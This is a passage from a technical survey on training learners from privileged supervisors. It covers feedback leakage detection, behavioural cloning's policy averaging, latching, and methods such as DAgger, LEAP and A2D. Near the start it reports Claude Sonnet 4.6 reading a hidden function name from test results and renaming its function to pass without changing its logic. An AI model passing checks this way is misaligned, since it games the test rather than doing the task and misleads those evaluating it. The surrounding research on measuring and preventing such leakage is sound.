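Whether such comments teach the task depends on the requirement they address. One rubric for reviewing a podcast requires current, sourced statistics, which a competent reviewer might check unprompted. In another task, the learner acts as a strength coach for women, and a user who plays on a men's netball team asks for a training plan. The learner correctly refused, but failed because the rubric required the refusal to mention the user's gender explicitly. A comment about that requirement mostly teaches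 the learner what the grader checks for.

A clearer case occurs in 15 of 100 programming tasks, where the tests call a function whose name is not in the instructions. A learner can pass these tasks only by guessing the name or reading it in the feedback. On one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed, saw the name in the test results, renamed its function without changing the logic, and passed. Yen and colleagues excluded all 15 tasks from their main programming comparisons.

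Telling a learner about unstated requirements is still legitimate if the experiment is about working with a user, since users often mention requirements only after seeing a draft. Yen and colleagues openly describe success with detailed test results as success with that information. To test whether the learner got better at the task itself, a designer could show the supervisor half of the rubric and score the learner on the other half.

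### How far to trust a leak detector

String matching finds exact statements of the answer but misses equivalent ones. It also raises false alarms, such as flagging a comment that mentions step 6 when the answer is 6. *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025) found the answer word for word in about 8 per cent of a small tutor model's hints and 2 per cent of a large one's, and notes that some of these matches are false. It also found that, for most languages, the answer appeared in almost none of the hints after which a student model corrected itself. This is more reassuring than the overall rate because those are the hints that raise the score.

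A model judge can recognise paraphrases, but its verdicts depend on its instructions. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) used a judge to decide whether a comment leaked confidential information that "trivially helped" the student, a criterion that leaves much to the judge's discretion. The judge flagged at most 5 per cent of comments, and the fewest when the supervisor had no reference answer. The rate for such a supervisor is a useful baseline because it reflects the judge's false alarms and the answers the supervisor worked out for itself. The increase above that baseline estimates how much leakage comes from access to the reference.

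A low flagged rate limits false alarms but not missed leaks. If a judge catches only one leak in ten, a flagged rate of 0.3 per cent could mean a true rate of 3 per cent. The experimenter can measure the share of leaks the judge catches by planting leaks of each grade among the comments and counting how many it finds. The experimenter can also read unflagged comments by hand, but would have to read about 1,000 without finding a leak to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.3 per cent of them contain one.

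*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tests how well one model can continue another's partial reasoning. It checked its detectors against 37 to 100 hand-labeled sentences per set of problems, then recomputed the scores without credit for cases where the reasoning had already given the answer. The new ranking of models agreed fairly well with the old one, with a correlation of 0.81. In *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026), removing comments that leaked answers did not change which feedback style had the best results, but two of that style's five significant advantages disappeared, possibly in part because the sample was smaller.

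Checking for leaks is harder when feedback is given over several turns. If 0.3 per cent of comments leak and leaks are independent, a conversation with nine comments has a 2.7 per cent chance of containing at least one leak. If 5 per cent of comments leak, the chance is 37 per cent. Comments can also add up to an answer even when none of them counts as a leak under either definition. A learner told only "too high" or "too low" can find any whole number from 1 to 100 within seven guesses by halving the range each time. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so ten guesses are enough, and Jiang and colleagues allowed ten attempts.

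The judge therefore needs to read the whole conversation. Another check is to give a separate model all the comments without the problem and ask it for the answer. The model can't solve a problem it hasn't seen, so if it often guesses correctly, the comments give away the answer.

### Separating learning from elimination

GPQA's multiple-choice questions have four options, so a learner told only whether each answer is right or wrong could score 100 per cent by its fourth attempt, without understanding any science, if it never repeated a rejected option. Jiang and colleagues found that their learners did not eliminate options this way and often stuck to one or two. Still, Llama 4 Maverick reached 85.9 per cent on GPQA with right-or-wrong verdicts alone and 96.5 per cent with full comments, so only the 10.6-point difference can be attributed to the comments' content. Choi and colleagues avoided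 the problem by removing the options and asking for a written answer.

Retries without feedback show how much a learner gains from having more attempts. Verdicts without comments add what it gains from ruling out answers and knowing that something is wrong. Yen and colleagues ran both controls on 40 programming tasks, using the versions without the naming fault. Sonnet 4.6 solved 35.8 per cent within five independent attempts, 61.7 per cent when it also learned that each attempt had failed, and 97.5 per cent when it saw the failed tests. The figures for Qwen3 Coder Flash were 32.5, 32.5 and 45.8 per cent. Because the bare verdict helped Sonnet but not Qwen, the experimenter has to run these controls for every learner in the comparison.

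A supervisor without the privileged information shows what ordinary criticism contributes. It should use the same model and instructions, without the reference answer or rubric. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* compares three versions of its supervisor, given either no privileged information, the final answer or the full solution.

The most direct check is to test the model on new problems, especially without a supervisor. Klissarov and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics conversations and then tested it without a supervisor on ten other multi-turn tasks. Its average score was 51.7, compared with 46.9 before training and 46.5 after ordinary training on single answers. Its score rose from 75 to 87.5 on maze navigation but fell from 21.3 to 18.7 on code editing. Because no supervisor was present, the gains can't come from answers leaked during the test.

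An experimenter can do the same on a small scale after any conversation. Suppose the learner has reached 47 with the supervisor's help, and the next problem is to count the numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 4 or by 6. There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6, and 8 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 33. A learner that still ignores the overlap will answer 41, and one that subtracts the 6 copied from the earlier comment will answer 35.

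## What behavioural cloning learns when the supervisor's information is hidden

Suppose an experiment passes every check for leaks, so privileged information reaches the learner only through the supervisor's actions. The supervisor will still act differently in situations that look identical to the learner. A clone has to respond to all of them in the same way, and a short calculation gives that response.

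### The clone averages the supervisor's policy

Take one observation $o$ that several states $s$ can produce, and let $\mu(s\mid o)$ be the share of the training examples with that observation that come from state $s$. The clone uses the same probabilities $\pi(a\mid o)$ in all of these states, so its expected log loss at $o$ is

$$-\sum_s \mu(s\mid o)\sum_a \pi^{\text{sup}}(a\mid s)\log \pi(a\mid o)\;=\;-\sum_a \bar\pi(a\mid o)\log \pi(a\mid o),$$

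$$\text{where}\quad \bar\pi(a\mid o)=\sum_s \mu(s\mid o)\,\pi^{\text{sup}}(a\mid s).$$

The right-hand side adds up the same terms in a different order. It depends on the supervisor only through $\bar\pi$, the average of the supervisor's policy over the states that look like $o$. By Gibbs' inequality, the sum is smallest when $\pi$ equals $\bar\pi$, so the best possible clone is this average. In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues call this result policy averaging and call the difference between the supervisor's policy and the clone's the *imitation gap*.

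For example, suppose three states look alike and make up 30, 10 and 60 per cent of the examples. The supervisor turns left in the first, waits in the second and turns right in the third. The clone learns to turn left with probability 0.3, wait with probability 0.1 and turn right with probability 0.6, whichever state it is in. Its loss cannot fall below 0.90, however many examples it gets.

The result assumes that the clone's network can represent the average and that training finds it. The weights $\mu$ depend on which policy chose the actions during data collection, so changing that policy can change the average even if the supervisor stays the same.

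A clone trained with squared error learns the supervisor's average action. If the supervisor steers 30 degrees left around an obstacle half the time and 30 degrees right the other half, for reasons the learner can't see, the clone steers straight into the obstacle. A clone trained with the log loss at least picks one of the supervisor's two actions.

### Poisoned Doors: worse than the best uninformed policy

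Averaging can lose far more reward than the missing information would add. In Poisoned Doors, a game from the same paper, the agent opens one of four doors. Door 1 always gives a reward of 1 but has a combination lock, whose code is the same in every episode. The other three are unlocked. One of them, chosen at random each episode, gives a reward of 2, and the other two give −2. The supervisor knows which door gives 2 and opens it immediately.

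| Policy | What it does | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Opens the door that pays 2 | 2 |
| Best uninformed policy | Enters the code at door 1 | 1 |
| Clone | Opens door 2, 3 or 4 at random | (2 − 2 − 2)/3 = −2/3 |

Lacking the hidden information lowers the reward by 1, the difference between the first two rows. Copying a supervisor that has this information lowers the clone's reward by a further 1.67. The clone would do better by entering a wrong code at door 1, which gives a reward of 0.

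More demonstrations would only make the clone's estimates of the same three probabilities more precise. Labels on the learner's own states don't help either, because at the start of every episode the supervisor would still name the door that has a reward of 2.

The training loss doesn't show how badly the clone performs, since it doesn't include the reward. The best clone has a loss of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ in this game. If the two bad doors gave a reward of 1.5 instead of −2, the demonstrations, the clone and its loss would be the same, but the clone would earn 1.67 and beat the locked door.

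Weihs and colleagues used a ten-digit code of 0s, 1s and 2s, so a random guess has a 1 in 59,049 chance of being right. Methods that only imitate scored −0.59, close to the predicted −2/3. Reinforcement learning alone scored 0, and combinations of imitation and reinforcement learning scored −0.17. A learner that starts by cloning the supervisor has to unlearn its preference for the unlocked doors and then find the code by luck. ADVISOR, the paper's proposed method, relies on the reward where the learner cannot copy the supervisor, and it scored 1.

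### A supervisor that never searches

In Poisoned Doors, the learner can't find out which door gives a reward before it has to choose. In many other tasks the learner can find the hidden information before acting on it, but a fully informed supervisor never demonstrates how. For example, the shortest-path planners for house navigation never demonstrated searching.

Weihs and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor they call the one-dimensional lighthouse. The agent starts in the middle, $N$ cells from each end, and the goal is at one end. The learner sees only $i$ cells in each direction. The supervisor knows where the goal is and walks straight to it.

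The best uninformed policy picks a direction, walks until it can see the end, and turns back if the goal isn't there. The clone never learns this. In the states where it has seen neither end, the supervisor's label is "left" half the time and "right" half the time, so the clone steps at random. A random walk takes $d^2$ steps on average to get $d$ cells from its start. Once the learner sees an end, it knows where the goal is and has $N$ steps left on average. The expected number of steps is therefore:

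| Policy | Formula | $N=4$, $i=1$ | $N=20$, $i=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | $N$ | 4 | 20 |
| Best uninformed policy | $(N-i)+N$ | 7 | 39 |
| Clone | $(N-i)^2+N$ | 13 | 381 |

These figures apply when the agent's earlier moves reveal nothing about the goal, for example when a random walker visits the training states and the supervisor labels them.

In a two-dimensional version, Weihs and colleagues varied how far the supervisor could see and trained 25 clones for each combination of supervisor and learner. Clones were nearly optimal when both could see equally far. They were much slower when the supervisor could see even slightly farther than the learner, although the largest difference did not always produce the slowest clone.

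A second set of tasks involves an action whose only use is to gather information. The agent crosses a grid with ten walls, and in one version it starts in the dark and can switch on a light. The supervisor always takes the shortest path and never touches the switch, because it doesn't need the light. Imitation-only methods scored 0.96 out of 1 with the light on. They scored 0.11 on a grid of the same size in the dark, although using the switch once would have lit the grid for the rest of the episode.

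### When the average is a good policy: posterior sampling

The same averaging can make the clone explore well if its input includes the history of earlier actions and their outcomes. The resulting strategy is called *posterior sampling*, or Thompson sampling.

In a *bandit* problem, an agent might face five slot machine arms, one of which pays best. The agent tracks the probability that each arm is the best, given everything it has observed. In each round it picks an arm at random according to these probabilities, pulls it, and updates the probabilities from the result. If arm 1 has a probability of 0.6 and arm 2 has 0.3, the agent pulls arm 1 in 60 per cent of such cases and arm 2 in 30 per cent. It therefore explores while uncertain and stops as the evidence accumulates.

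A clone can learn this strategy without calculating any of these probabilities explicitly. Let $D$ be the history, $\tau$ the hidden task and $a^*_\tau$ the best action in that task. If the supervisor always labels the best action, the average policy is

$$\bar\pi(a\mid D)=\sum_\tau P(\tau\mid D)\,\mathbf{1}[a=a^*_\tau]=P(a\text{ is the best action}\mid D).$$

Drawing an action from the clone is then the same as posterior sampling.

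Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by training a transformer on five-armed bandits, with histories of up to 500 pulls as input and the best arm as the label. On 200 new bandits, it did about as well as Thompson sampling and another standard exploration algorithm, although nobody had trained it to explore. They also tested it in a dark room of 10 by 10 cells, with rewards only at an unknown goal. Given histories of random moves that earned 1.1 on average, the model earned 61.5 on goals that were not in its training data.

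Lin, Bai and Mei (2024) proved a more general version in *Transformers as Decision Makers*. One algorithm gathers the histories, a supervisor labels them, and the clone learns the supervisor's average policy given the history. The first algorithm doesn't have to perform well, but the bound on the clone's error grows with the square root of a ratio that measures how much the training histories differ from those of the policy the clone is learning. If the training pulls are uniformly random over five arms and the policy's choices are completely predictable, the ratio grows fivefold with every step and reaches nearly ten million after ten. The bound is probably pessimistic, given how well the transformer did with much longer histories.

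Posterior sampling is limited to actions that are best in some possible task, so it would never enter the code in Poisoned Doors or switch on the light. It learns by acting on guesses instead. Suppose the door that gives a reward of 2 stays the same for $K$ episodes and the learner remembers what it found. It opens one bad door on average before finding the right one, so for three or more episodes its expected total reward is $2(K-1)-2=2K-4$. Entering the code every time gives a total reward of $K$. The two strategies are equal after four episodes, and posterior sampling is ahead after that.

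Lee and colleagues' proof also requires that each action in the history depend only on what had been observed by then, not on the hidden task. Random actions and the actions of any algorithm without privileged information meet this condition, but the recorded actions of an informed supervisor do not.

### Latching: when the clone takes its own actions for the supervisor's

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a game in which one box contains a prize and the other a frog. The supervisor knows which is which, so every recording shows a box being opened and the prize found. A model trained to predict these recordings gives each box a probability of one half as the first action. If the model then samples from this prediction to choose a box and selects box 1, it predicts that the box contains the prize with probability 1, when the correct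 probability is one half, because the opened box always contained the prize in the recordings.

The error comes from the model using its own action as evidence about the world. The supervisor's choice of box 1 is excellent evidence of where the prize is, but a random choice provides none. In causal inference terms, the model *conditions* on its own action when it should treat it as an *intervention*, from which the agent can learn only by observing the consequences.

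Over many steps this mistake produces latching. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, study it in a version of a bandit introduced by Ortega and colleagues. At the start of each episode, one of the arms becomes the right one, $c$, and the supervisor knows which. After each pull $a_i$ the learner gets positive or negative feedback $o_i$, which is sometimes wrong. A clone trained on the supervisor's recordings effectively uses the *off-policy* posterior for the right arm:

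$$p_{\text{off}}(c\mid h_t)\;\propto\; p(c)\prod_{i<t}\pi^{\text{sup}}(a_i\mid c)\,P(o_i\mid a_i,c)$$

The *on-policy* posterior, which is correct when the learner has chosen the actions itself, leaves out the supervisor's probabilities:

$$p_{\text{on}}(c\mid h_t)\;\propto\; p(c)\prod_{i<t}P(o_i\mid a_i,c)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history before step $t$, and $p(c)$ is the same for every arm.

Suppose there are five arms, the supervisor pulls the right one 90 per cent of the time, and 20 per cent of the feedback is flipped. The supervisor pulls each particular wrong arm 2.5 per cent of the time. The learner's first pull is random, and the feedback is negative. The weights are:

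| Posterior | Weight if the pulled arm is right | Weight for each of the other four arms | Probability that the pulled arm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy (the clone's) | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.025 × 0.8 = 0.02 | 0.18/0.26 = 0.69 |
| On-policy (correct) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2/3.4 = 0.06 |

The clone therefore pulls the same arm again 63 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent if it used the correct posterior.

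Further failures make the error worse. If the clone pulls the arm a second and a third time and gets negative feedback each time, its probability for that arm rises from 0.69 to 0.95 and then 0.99, while the correct value falls from 0.06 to 0.015 and then 0.004. The supervisor is 36 times as likely to pull an arm when that arm is right as when it is wrong (0.9/0.025), but negative feedback is only four times as likely for a wrong arm as for the right one. Each failed pull therefore multiplies the clone's odds for that arm over any other by 36/4 = 9.

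Much cleaner feedback reverses this. If 1 per cent of the feedback is flipped, negative feedback is 99 times as likely for a wrong arm as for the right one, and each failure multiplies the odds by 36/99, or about 0.36. The clone's probability for the arm is then 0.08 after one failure and 0.03 after two. The two effects cancel at a flip rate of 1 in 37, or 2.7 per cent.

A better supervisor makes latching more likely. If the supervisor never pulls a wrong arm, the clone's first pull raises its probability that the arm is correct to 1, and feedback that has any chance of being wrong cannot lower it. If the supervisor is right only 60 per cent of the time, it is six times as likely to pull a given arm when that arm is correct as when it is wrong. A pull followed by failure then lowers the clone's probability for the arm, provided the flip rate is below 1 in 7. An experimenter who builds a perfect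 supervisor to get clean labels therefore makes latching most likely in a clone with a memory.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each way of treating past actions, with a supervisor that is right 60 per cent of the time. One clone pulled the same wrong arm 19 times and was rewarded five times, another settled on a different wrong arm, and the third found the best one. All three learners that treated their actions as interventions were pulling the best arm nearly every time by the end. Six runs only illustrate the effect, but Swamy and colleagues repeated the comparison across many combinations of supervisor error and feedback error, with 2,000 pulls per episode and 100 trials per combination. With the on-policy posterior, the learner matched the supervisor wherever the feedback carried any information. With the off-policy posterior, it matched the supervisor for some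 combinations, but for others it kept pulling its first arm for the whole episode and was right only one time in five. Near the boundaries between these outcomes, a slight change in either error rate can turn a successful clone into one that performs no better than chance.

These learners computed their posteriors exactly, so more demonstrations or a larger network would not have helped. Prediction error on held-out recordings would not reveal the problem, because in the supervisor's recordings an arm that got negative feedback on the first pull is the right one 69 per cent of the time.

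### Latching outside the bandit

Swamy and colleagues list several driving studies in which a learner with access to the past repeated its previous steering, braking or acceleration. Other researchers call this the *copycat problem*. It resembles the causal confusion in the dashboard-light example. In the bandit, however, the clone has no better input to choose, because the supervisor's past actions are good evidence about the hidden arm until the clone takes over.

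The lighthouse corridor shows how memory changes a clone's behaviour. If the supervisor chooses the actions during data collection, a first step to the right occurs only when the goal is on the right. So a clone that remembers its moves takes its first step at random and then keeps walking in the same direction. It reaches an end of the corridor much sooner than a clone without memory, which takes every step at random. Half the time the goal is at the other end, and the data contains no examples of what to do in that case.

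Language models can have the same problem, because the text they generate becomes part of their input. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant assistant that guesses cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects it twice, but it repeats the guess each time the question comes up again. They do not measure how often real models do this. They expect little harm when the other observations reveal the hidden information, for example when the customer has pasted in the menu.

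The same conditioning is useful in one case, posterior sampling in a task with many steps, which draws one possible task at the start of an episode and acts on it until the end. To make a clone do this, Lee and colleagues add the actions taken so far in the current episode to its input. In training, those actions are optimal for the hidden task, so at test time the clone treats its own first action as optimal and latches onto a task consistent with it for the rest of the episode. The results of earlier episodes are in a separate part of the input, where the actions are not evidence about the task, so the clone can correct a bad guess in the next episode.

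### When on-policy training catches up

What a clone makes of its own past actions depends on whose actions were in its training histories:

| Actions in the training histories | Label | Effect of the clone's own past actions at test time |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor's | The supervisor's next action | They count as evidence about the hidden state, so the clone may latch |
| Random, or chosen without privileged information | The best action | Only their results count, and the clone approximates posterior sampling |
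| The learner's own, as in DAgger | What the supervisor would do now | Only their results count |

DAgger was originally meant to give the learner examples in unfamiliar states, which helps less if the learner can reproduce the supervisor exactly. Ortega and colleagues point out that when the supervisor has information hidden from the learner, the learner needs labels on its own histories for a different reason, which is that the bias remains without them no matter how much data it has.

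Ordinary recordings can't supply such labels. If the learner picks arm 3 where the recorded supervisor picked arm 1, the rest of the recording still shows what happened after arm 1. The experimenter could switch to another recording that starts with arm 3, but the right arm may be different there.

Swamy and colleagues set out when on-policy training is enough. They consider tasks in which the hidden information stays fixed for a whole episode, and they need two main conditions:

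- *Identifiability*: as the history grows, it reveals what the learner needs to know about the hidden information. In the bandit this fails only when exactly half of the feedback is flipped.
- *Recoverability*: the most that a single mistake can cost, written $u$ in DAgger's guarantee and $H$ here, is much smaller than the length of the episode. In the bandit a wrong pull costs one round.

The set of available policies must also include one whose errors die out over time.

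Swamy and colleagues bound the difference in average reward per step between supervisor and learner, in the limit of very long episodes. For on-policy training, this difference is at most $H$ times the error that persists in the long run, so it goes to zero if the learner eventually acts as the supervisor would. For behavioural cloning, the bound is the sum of the errors over all steps, including the early errors that a learner without the information can hardly avoid. For example, if the error is 0.5 in each of the first ten steps and zero afterwards, the on-policy bound is zero and the cloning bound is 5. With rewards between −1 and 1, the difference can't exceed 2, so a bound of 5 guarantees nothing. Swamy and colleagues also prove that on some tasks cloning does as badly as its bound allows, up to a constant factor. Methods such as GAIL, which let the learner act in the environment but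 don't query the supervisor, have a guarantee similar to DAgger's.

The guarantee averages over a long episode, so early mistakes have little effect on it. Twenty wrong pulls hardly matter in an episode of 2,000, but they would in an episode of 25. Poisoned Doors meets neither condition, because the learner gets no clue before it chooses and cannot try again afterwards.

Swamy and colleagues tested the theory on the kind of task in Bagnell's slides, where only the supervisor knows a simulated robot's target speed. With the HalfCheetah robot, the learner saw only whether its speed was above or below the target. With the Ant robot, the learner received the target after 200 steps. They trained clones and DAgger learners on either the current observation alone or the last five steps, and ran each version four times.

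Adding the history lowered the clones' average reward on both robots, while the DAgger learners had no such sharp drop. The DAgger learners also predicted the supervisor's actions far better on the states they reached themselves. Telling the Ant learners the target reduced all of their errors, and reduced the DAgger learners' errors most. The experiment used only four runs per version and a short history of five steps, but the effect was in the same direction as in the bandit. This is a practical concern because adding a history is the standard remedy for missing information.

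### Hidden information that leaves no trace

Other theoretical work is more pessimistic. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) consider learning to drive from drone recordings of a motorway. The drone records the cars' positions and speeds but not their tail lights, and drivers react to the tail light of the car in front. The light is a hidden *confounder*, a variable that affects both the action and how well it turns out.

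In their numerical example, the right response depends on the light, which is on half the time regardless of the drone's data. The human driver always responds correctly and earns 1, while the clone earns 0.5. Every other policy that uses only the drone's data also earns 0.5, so the clone's whole loss comes from the missing information, and cloning is as good as the best uninformed policy here, unlike in Poisoned Doors.

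Zhang and colleagues give a proven test for when a learner can match the supervisor's reward, given a diagram of which variables affect which. The learner needs a set of inputs that accounts for every connection between action and reward except the action's own effect. If the tail light influenced the human driver but not the reward, a clone that used only positions and speeds would get as much reward as the driver, although it would often act differently. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the approach to tasks with several actions in a row and gives the example of car horns that a silent video doesn't record.

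Failing the test means that, in at least one possible world that fits the diagram, no policy matches the supervisor. Imitation may still work in other such worlds, and Zhang and colleagues show that the actual probabilities in the recordings can sometimes make it possible.

These negative results are compatible with the positive ones for on-policy training because the two sets of results cover different kinds of hidden information. In the tail light example, the learner makes a single decision, and nothing it observes reveals the light. In the bandit, the right arm stays the same for the whole episode, and every pull provides more evidence about it. Swamy and colleagues note that if the hidden information changes throughout the episode and each value affects only one step, a history doesn't help the learner estimate it. Whether a learner can catch up therefore depends on how long the privileged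 information stays the same and how strongly it affects what the learner observes later.

Some variables are hidden from the supervisor as well as the learner. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* gives the example of airline ticket prices. The people who set the profit margins know about seasonal demand, which is missing from the data. Operating costs also affect the final prices, but the people setting the margins don't know them in advance. If these costs persist from one week to the next, a clone with access to past prices learns to reproduce their effect as though it were part of the pricing strategy.

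The paper shows how to remove this second effect using recordings alone, and so recover the supervisor's average policy given the history. The method assumes that the unknown costs simply add to the price and that their influence disappears after a known number of steps. The algorithm uses only history old enough to be unrelated to the current costs. The longer the costs persist, the older this history must be, and the less information it contains about the current situation.

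## Changing the supervisor or the training when exact imitation is impossible

When cloning an informed supervisor produces a worse policy than the best uninformed one, the experimenter can limit the information the supervisor uses, train the supervisor to suit the learner, or also train the learner on reward. Each remedy changes something that a comparison of training methods would otherwise hold fixed.

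### LEAP: using privileged information without revealing it

*Better Than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2024) introduces LEAP, a method for training language models that act in text environments. It follows DAgger's loop, starting from a behavior-cloned policy, but the supervisor is also a language model and the labels include written reasons. The learner writes a reason before each action. When an attempt fails, the supervisor reads the history, the learner's reason and action, and the privileged state, then writes a better reason and action for the learner to train on.

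In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the privileged state lists the objects needed, their locations and the optimal actions. The supervisor is prompted to use this information without revealing it. In one example, the learner searches drawer after drawer for a phone that is in a desk. The supervisor points out that phones are often in desks and that searching desks is quicker. The learner can apply this advice in a new house, where knowing this phone's location wouldn't help.

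LEAP's guarantee shows why holding back can help. With $u$ for the most that one wrong action can cost, as in DAgger's guarantee, the learner's average reward per step satisfies

$$\frac{J(\pi)}{T}\;\ge\;\frac{J(\pi^{\text{sup}})}{T}-u\,(\epsilon+\gamma_N).$$

Here $\gamma_N$ is a training error that shrinks as the number of rounds $N$ grows. The *realisability gap* $\epsilon$ is the average difference between the supervisor's action probabilities and those of the best policy available to the learner. More rounds don't reduce this gap. Suppose $u=1$ and $\gamma_N$ is negligible. A supervisor that uses all its information might earn 0.9 per step with a gap of 0.5, which guarantees the learner 0.4. One that uses less of its information might earn 0.8 with a gap of 0.1, which guarantees the learner 0.7.

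Choudhury and Sodhi also describe a compromise supervisor that stays as close as possible to the informed policy while keeping its divergence from an uninformed version of itself to at most $\delta$. The realisability gap is then at most $\sqrt{2\delta}$, or 0.2 for $\delta=0.02$. A larger $\delta$ gives a better supervisor but a larger gap, so the best value lies in between. Calculating this policy requires the supervisor's probabilities, which GPT-4o did not provide, so the experiments rely on the prompt instead. They illustrate the trade-off but don't test the bound.

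With GPT-4o as supervisor and Llama 3 8B as learner, the cloned learner solved 65.7 per cent of 134 unfamiliar ALFWorld games. After one, two and three rounds of LEAP, it solved 91.0, 83.6 and 91.8 per cent. GPT-4o also scored 65.7 per cent, and Choudhury and Sodhi describe the learner as surpassing its teacher. But GPT-4o got that score without the privileged information it had when supervising, so the comparison doesn't show that the learner beat the supervisor that taught it.

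In WebShop, a simulated online shop, LEAP raised the learner's score from 29.4 to 61.8. On a set of command-line tasks, it raised a 70-billion-parameter learner from 60.3 to 71.8 per cent, about the same as GPT-4o's 71.3. An 8-billion-parameter learner reached only 49.9.

A stronger supervisor wasn't necessary in ALFWorld. Starting from the same clone, Llama 3 8B supervised itself with the privileged information and scored 82.1 per cent after one round and 91.8 per cent after two.

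LEAP also differs from cloning in other ways, including the amount of data and the situations it covers, so a second experiment isolates the effect of privilege better. Choudhury and Sodhi wrote five prompts, each telling the supervisor to use the privileged state more than the last, and ran one round of LEAP with each. The learner scored 73.1 per cent with the least privileged supervisor, 91 per cent with the middle one and 5.22 per cent with the most privileged one. Corrections that used little privileged information added about 7 points to the clone's score, and the better-balanced corrections from the middle supervisor added a further 18.

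The most privileged supervisor chose correct actions, but its written reasons stated where the hidden objects were. A learner trained on these reasons presumably learns to state locations it cannot know. The learner solved 7 of 134 games (5.22 per cent), far fewer than before the corrections. The prompts changed both the actions and the written reasons, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the drop.

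### Supervisors that have to search

An experimenter can also withhold the privileged information from the supervisor, rather than limit how the supervisor uses it. In the two-dimensional lighthouse task, the clones did well with a supervisor that saw only as far as they did, because it had to search for the goal and its labels showed them how to search. The supervisor also followed the best policy for its field of view, which is easy to work out on an open grid. In a larger task, finding that policy may be as hard as solving the learner's problem directly.

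Meher, He and colleagues (2026), in *Racing the Clock*, tried an intermediate amount of information. Their simulated robot has to find as many objects of one kind as it can, such as chairs, within a fixed number of actions. The learner, a vision-language model called Uni-NaVid, receives camera images, the instruction and a countdown. Two planners supervised separate copies of it:

- The *object-level* planner knows where every target is and only has to plan a route.
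- The *room-level* planner knows the rooms it has seen, what is visible through their doorways, and what such rooms tend to contain in other buildings. It doesn't know what is in a room until it enters.

Both planners choose the action with the highest expected number of finds, given the steps that remain. Suppose two doorways look alike and only one leads to chairs. The object-level planner always takes the right one, using information that the learner can't see. The room-level planner picks one, looks inside and moves on if the room is empty, and the learner can copy each of these steps.

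The object-level planner found more targets than the room-level planner, but the learner trained on it found fewer. With 2,000 steps in ten unfamiliar buildings, the learners found 72.7 per cent of reachable targets after room-level supervision and 65.5 per cent after object-level supervision. The room-level learner found more at every budget tested. Both learners had the same architecture, training settings, scenes and number of records, so the difference comes from the supervisors.

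The difference may not come entirely from what the supervisors knew, because they also planned in different units, one choosing the next object and the other the next room. A third supervisor simply headed for unexplored space, and its learner found 68.5 per cent, also more than the object-level supervisor's learner.

Limiting the supervisor keeps the methods in an experiment mostly comparable, because they can all still learn from the same frozen supervisor through the same kind of label. But the experimenter has to retrain all the baselines with the new supervisor, since a clone of the old one learned from different labels. The supervisor's own score also becomes a poor guide to how well it teaches.

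### Training the supervisor to suit the learner

In *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs*, Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2021) let the supervisor change during training. They demonstrate the problem in two small grid worlds, where the reward is −2 for each step, +20 for reaching the goal and −100 for hitting a hazard. In Frozen Lake, only the supervisor sees the weak ice. In Tiger Door, the goal is behind one of two doors and a hazard is behind the other, and the learner can press a button to find out which door hides the goal.

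| Policy | Frozen Lake | Tiger Door |
|---|---|---|
| Informed supervisor | 10.66 | 6 |
| Best uninformed policy | 4 | 2 |
| Learner trained with DAgger on a fixed supervisor | −26.6 | −54 |

The Tiger Door figures correspond to a seven-step walk. The supervisor earns 20 − 14 = 6. The learner copies the walk but picks the wrong door half the time, so it averages (6 − 114)/2 = −54. A learner that presses the button first takes two more steps and earns 2. On-policy labels don't teach it to do this, because the supervisor doesn't need the button and never recommends it.

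Warrington and colleagues' method, adaptive asymmetric DAgger or A2D, repeats three steps. It collects episodes, mostly under the learner's control. It then adjusts the supervisor by reinforcement learning, and finally trains the learner to imitate the adjusted supervisor. The second step is what distinguishes it from DAgger. Let $h$ be the learner's history and $Q(h,a)$ the return it can expect if it takes action $a$ and then continues with its own policy. The adjustment aims to increase

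$$\mathbb{E}_{s,h}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^{\text{sup}}(\cdot\mid s)}\bigl[Q(h,a)\bigr].$$

Because $Q$ depends on the history and not on the hidden state, the same action is best in every state that fits a given history. The supervisor therefore gains nothing by acting on information the learner doesn't have. In Tiger Door, the supervisor starts recommending the button, although its input already includes the hazard's location.

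A2D provably reaches the best uninformed policy if its updates are exact and the supervisor is flexible enough. In practice, Warrington and colleagues estimate the returns from sampled episodes, which can bias the adjustment, though they report that the bias is small in most environments. Over 20 runs, A2D was the only method that reliably found the best uninformed policy in both grids. Reinforcement learning on the learner's own images did not find it within the same budget.

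Another A2D experiment used a driving scene in which a child runs out from behind a parked truck in half the trials. The informed supervisor slows down only when there is a child, so a learner that imitates it approaches fast and brakes too late. A2D learned more slowly than imitation of the fixed supervisor, but it earned more reward and avoided hitting the child.

Another approach automatically removes the hidden information from the supervisor's input. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, May 2026) proposed this and tested it on two tasks. *RAIL* (Mammadov et al., November 2026) tested a more developed version on four tasks.

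RAIL trains two encoders, networks that turn an observation into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. One encodes the supervisor's observations and the other encodes the learner's. The training loss is low when the two embeddings of the same moment match and differ from those of other moments. Information that only the supervisor has doesn't help the embeddings match, so the encoders tend to discard it. The supervisor learns the task by reinforcement learning on its embeddings. At test time, the learner runs the same policy on embeddings of its own observations, with no separate cloning step.

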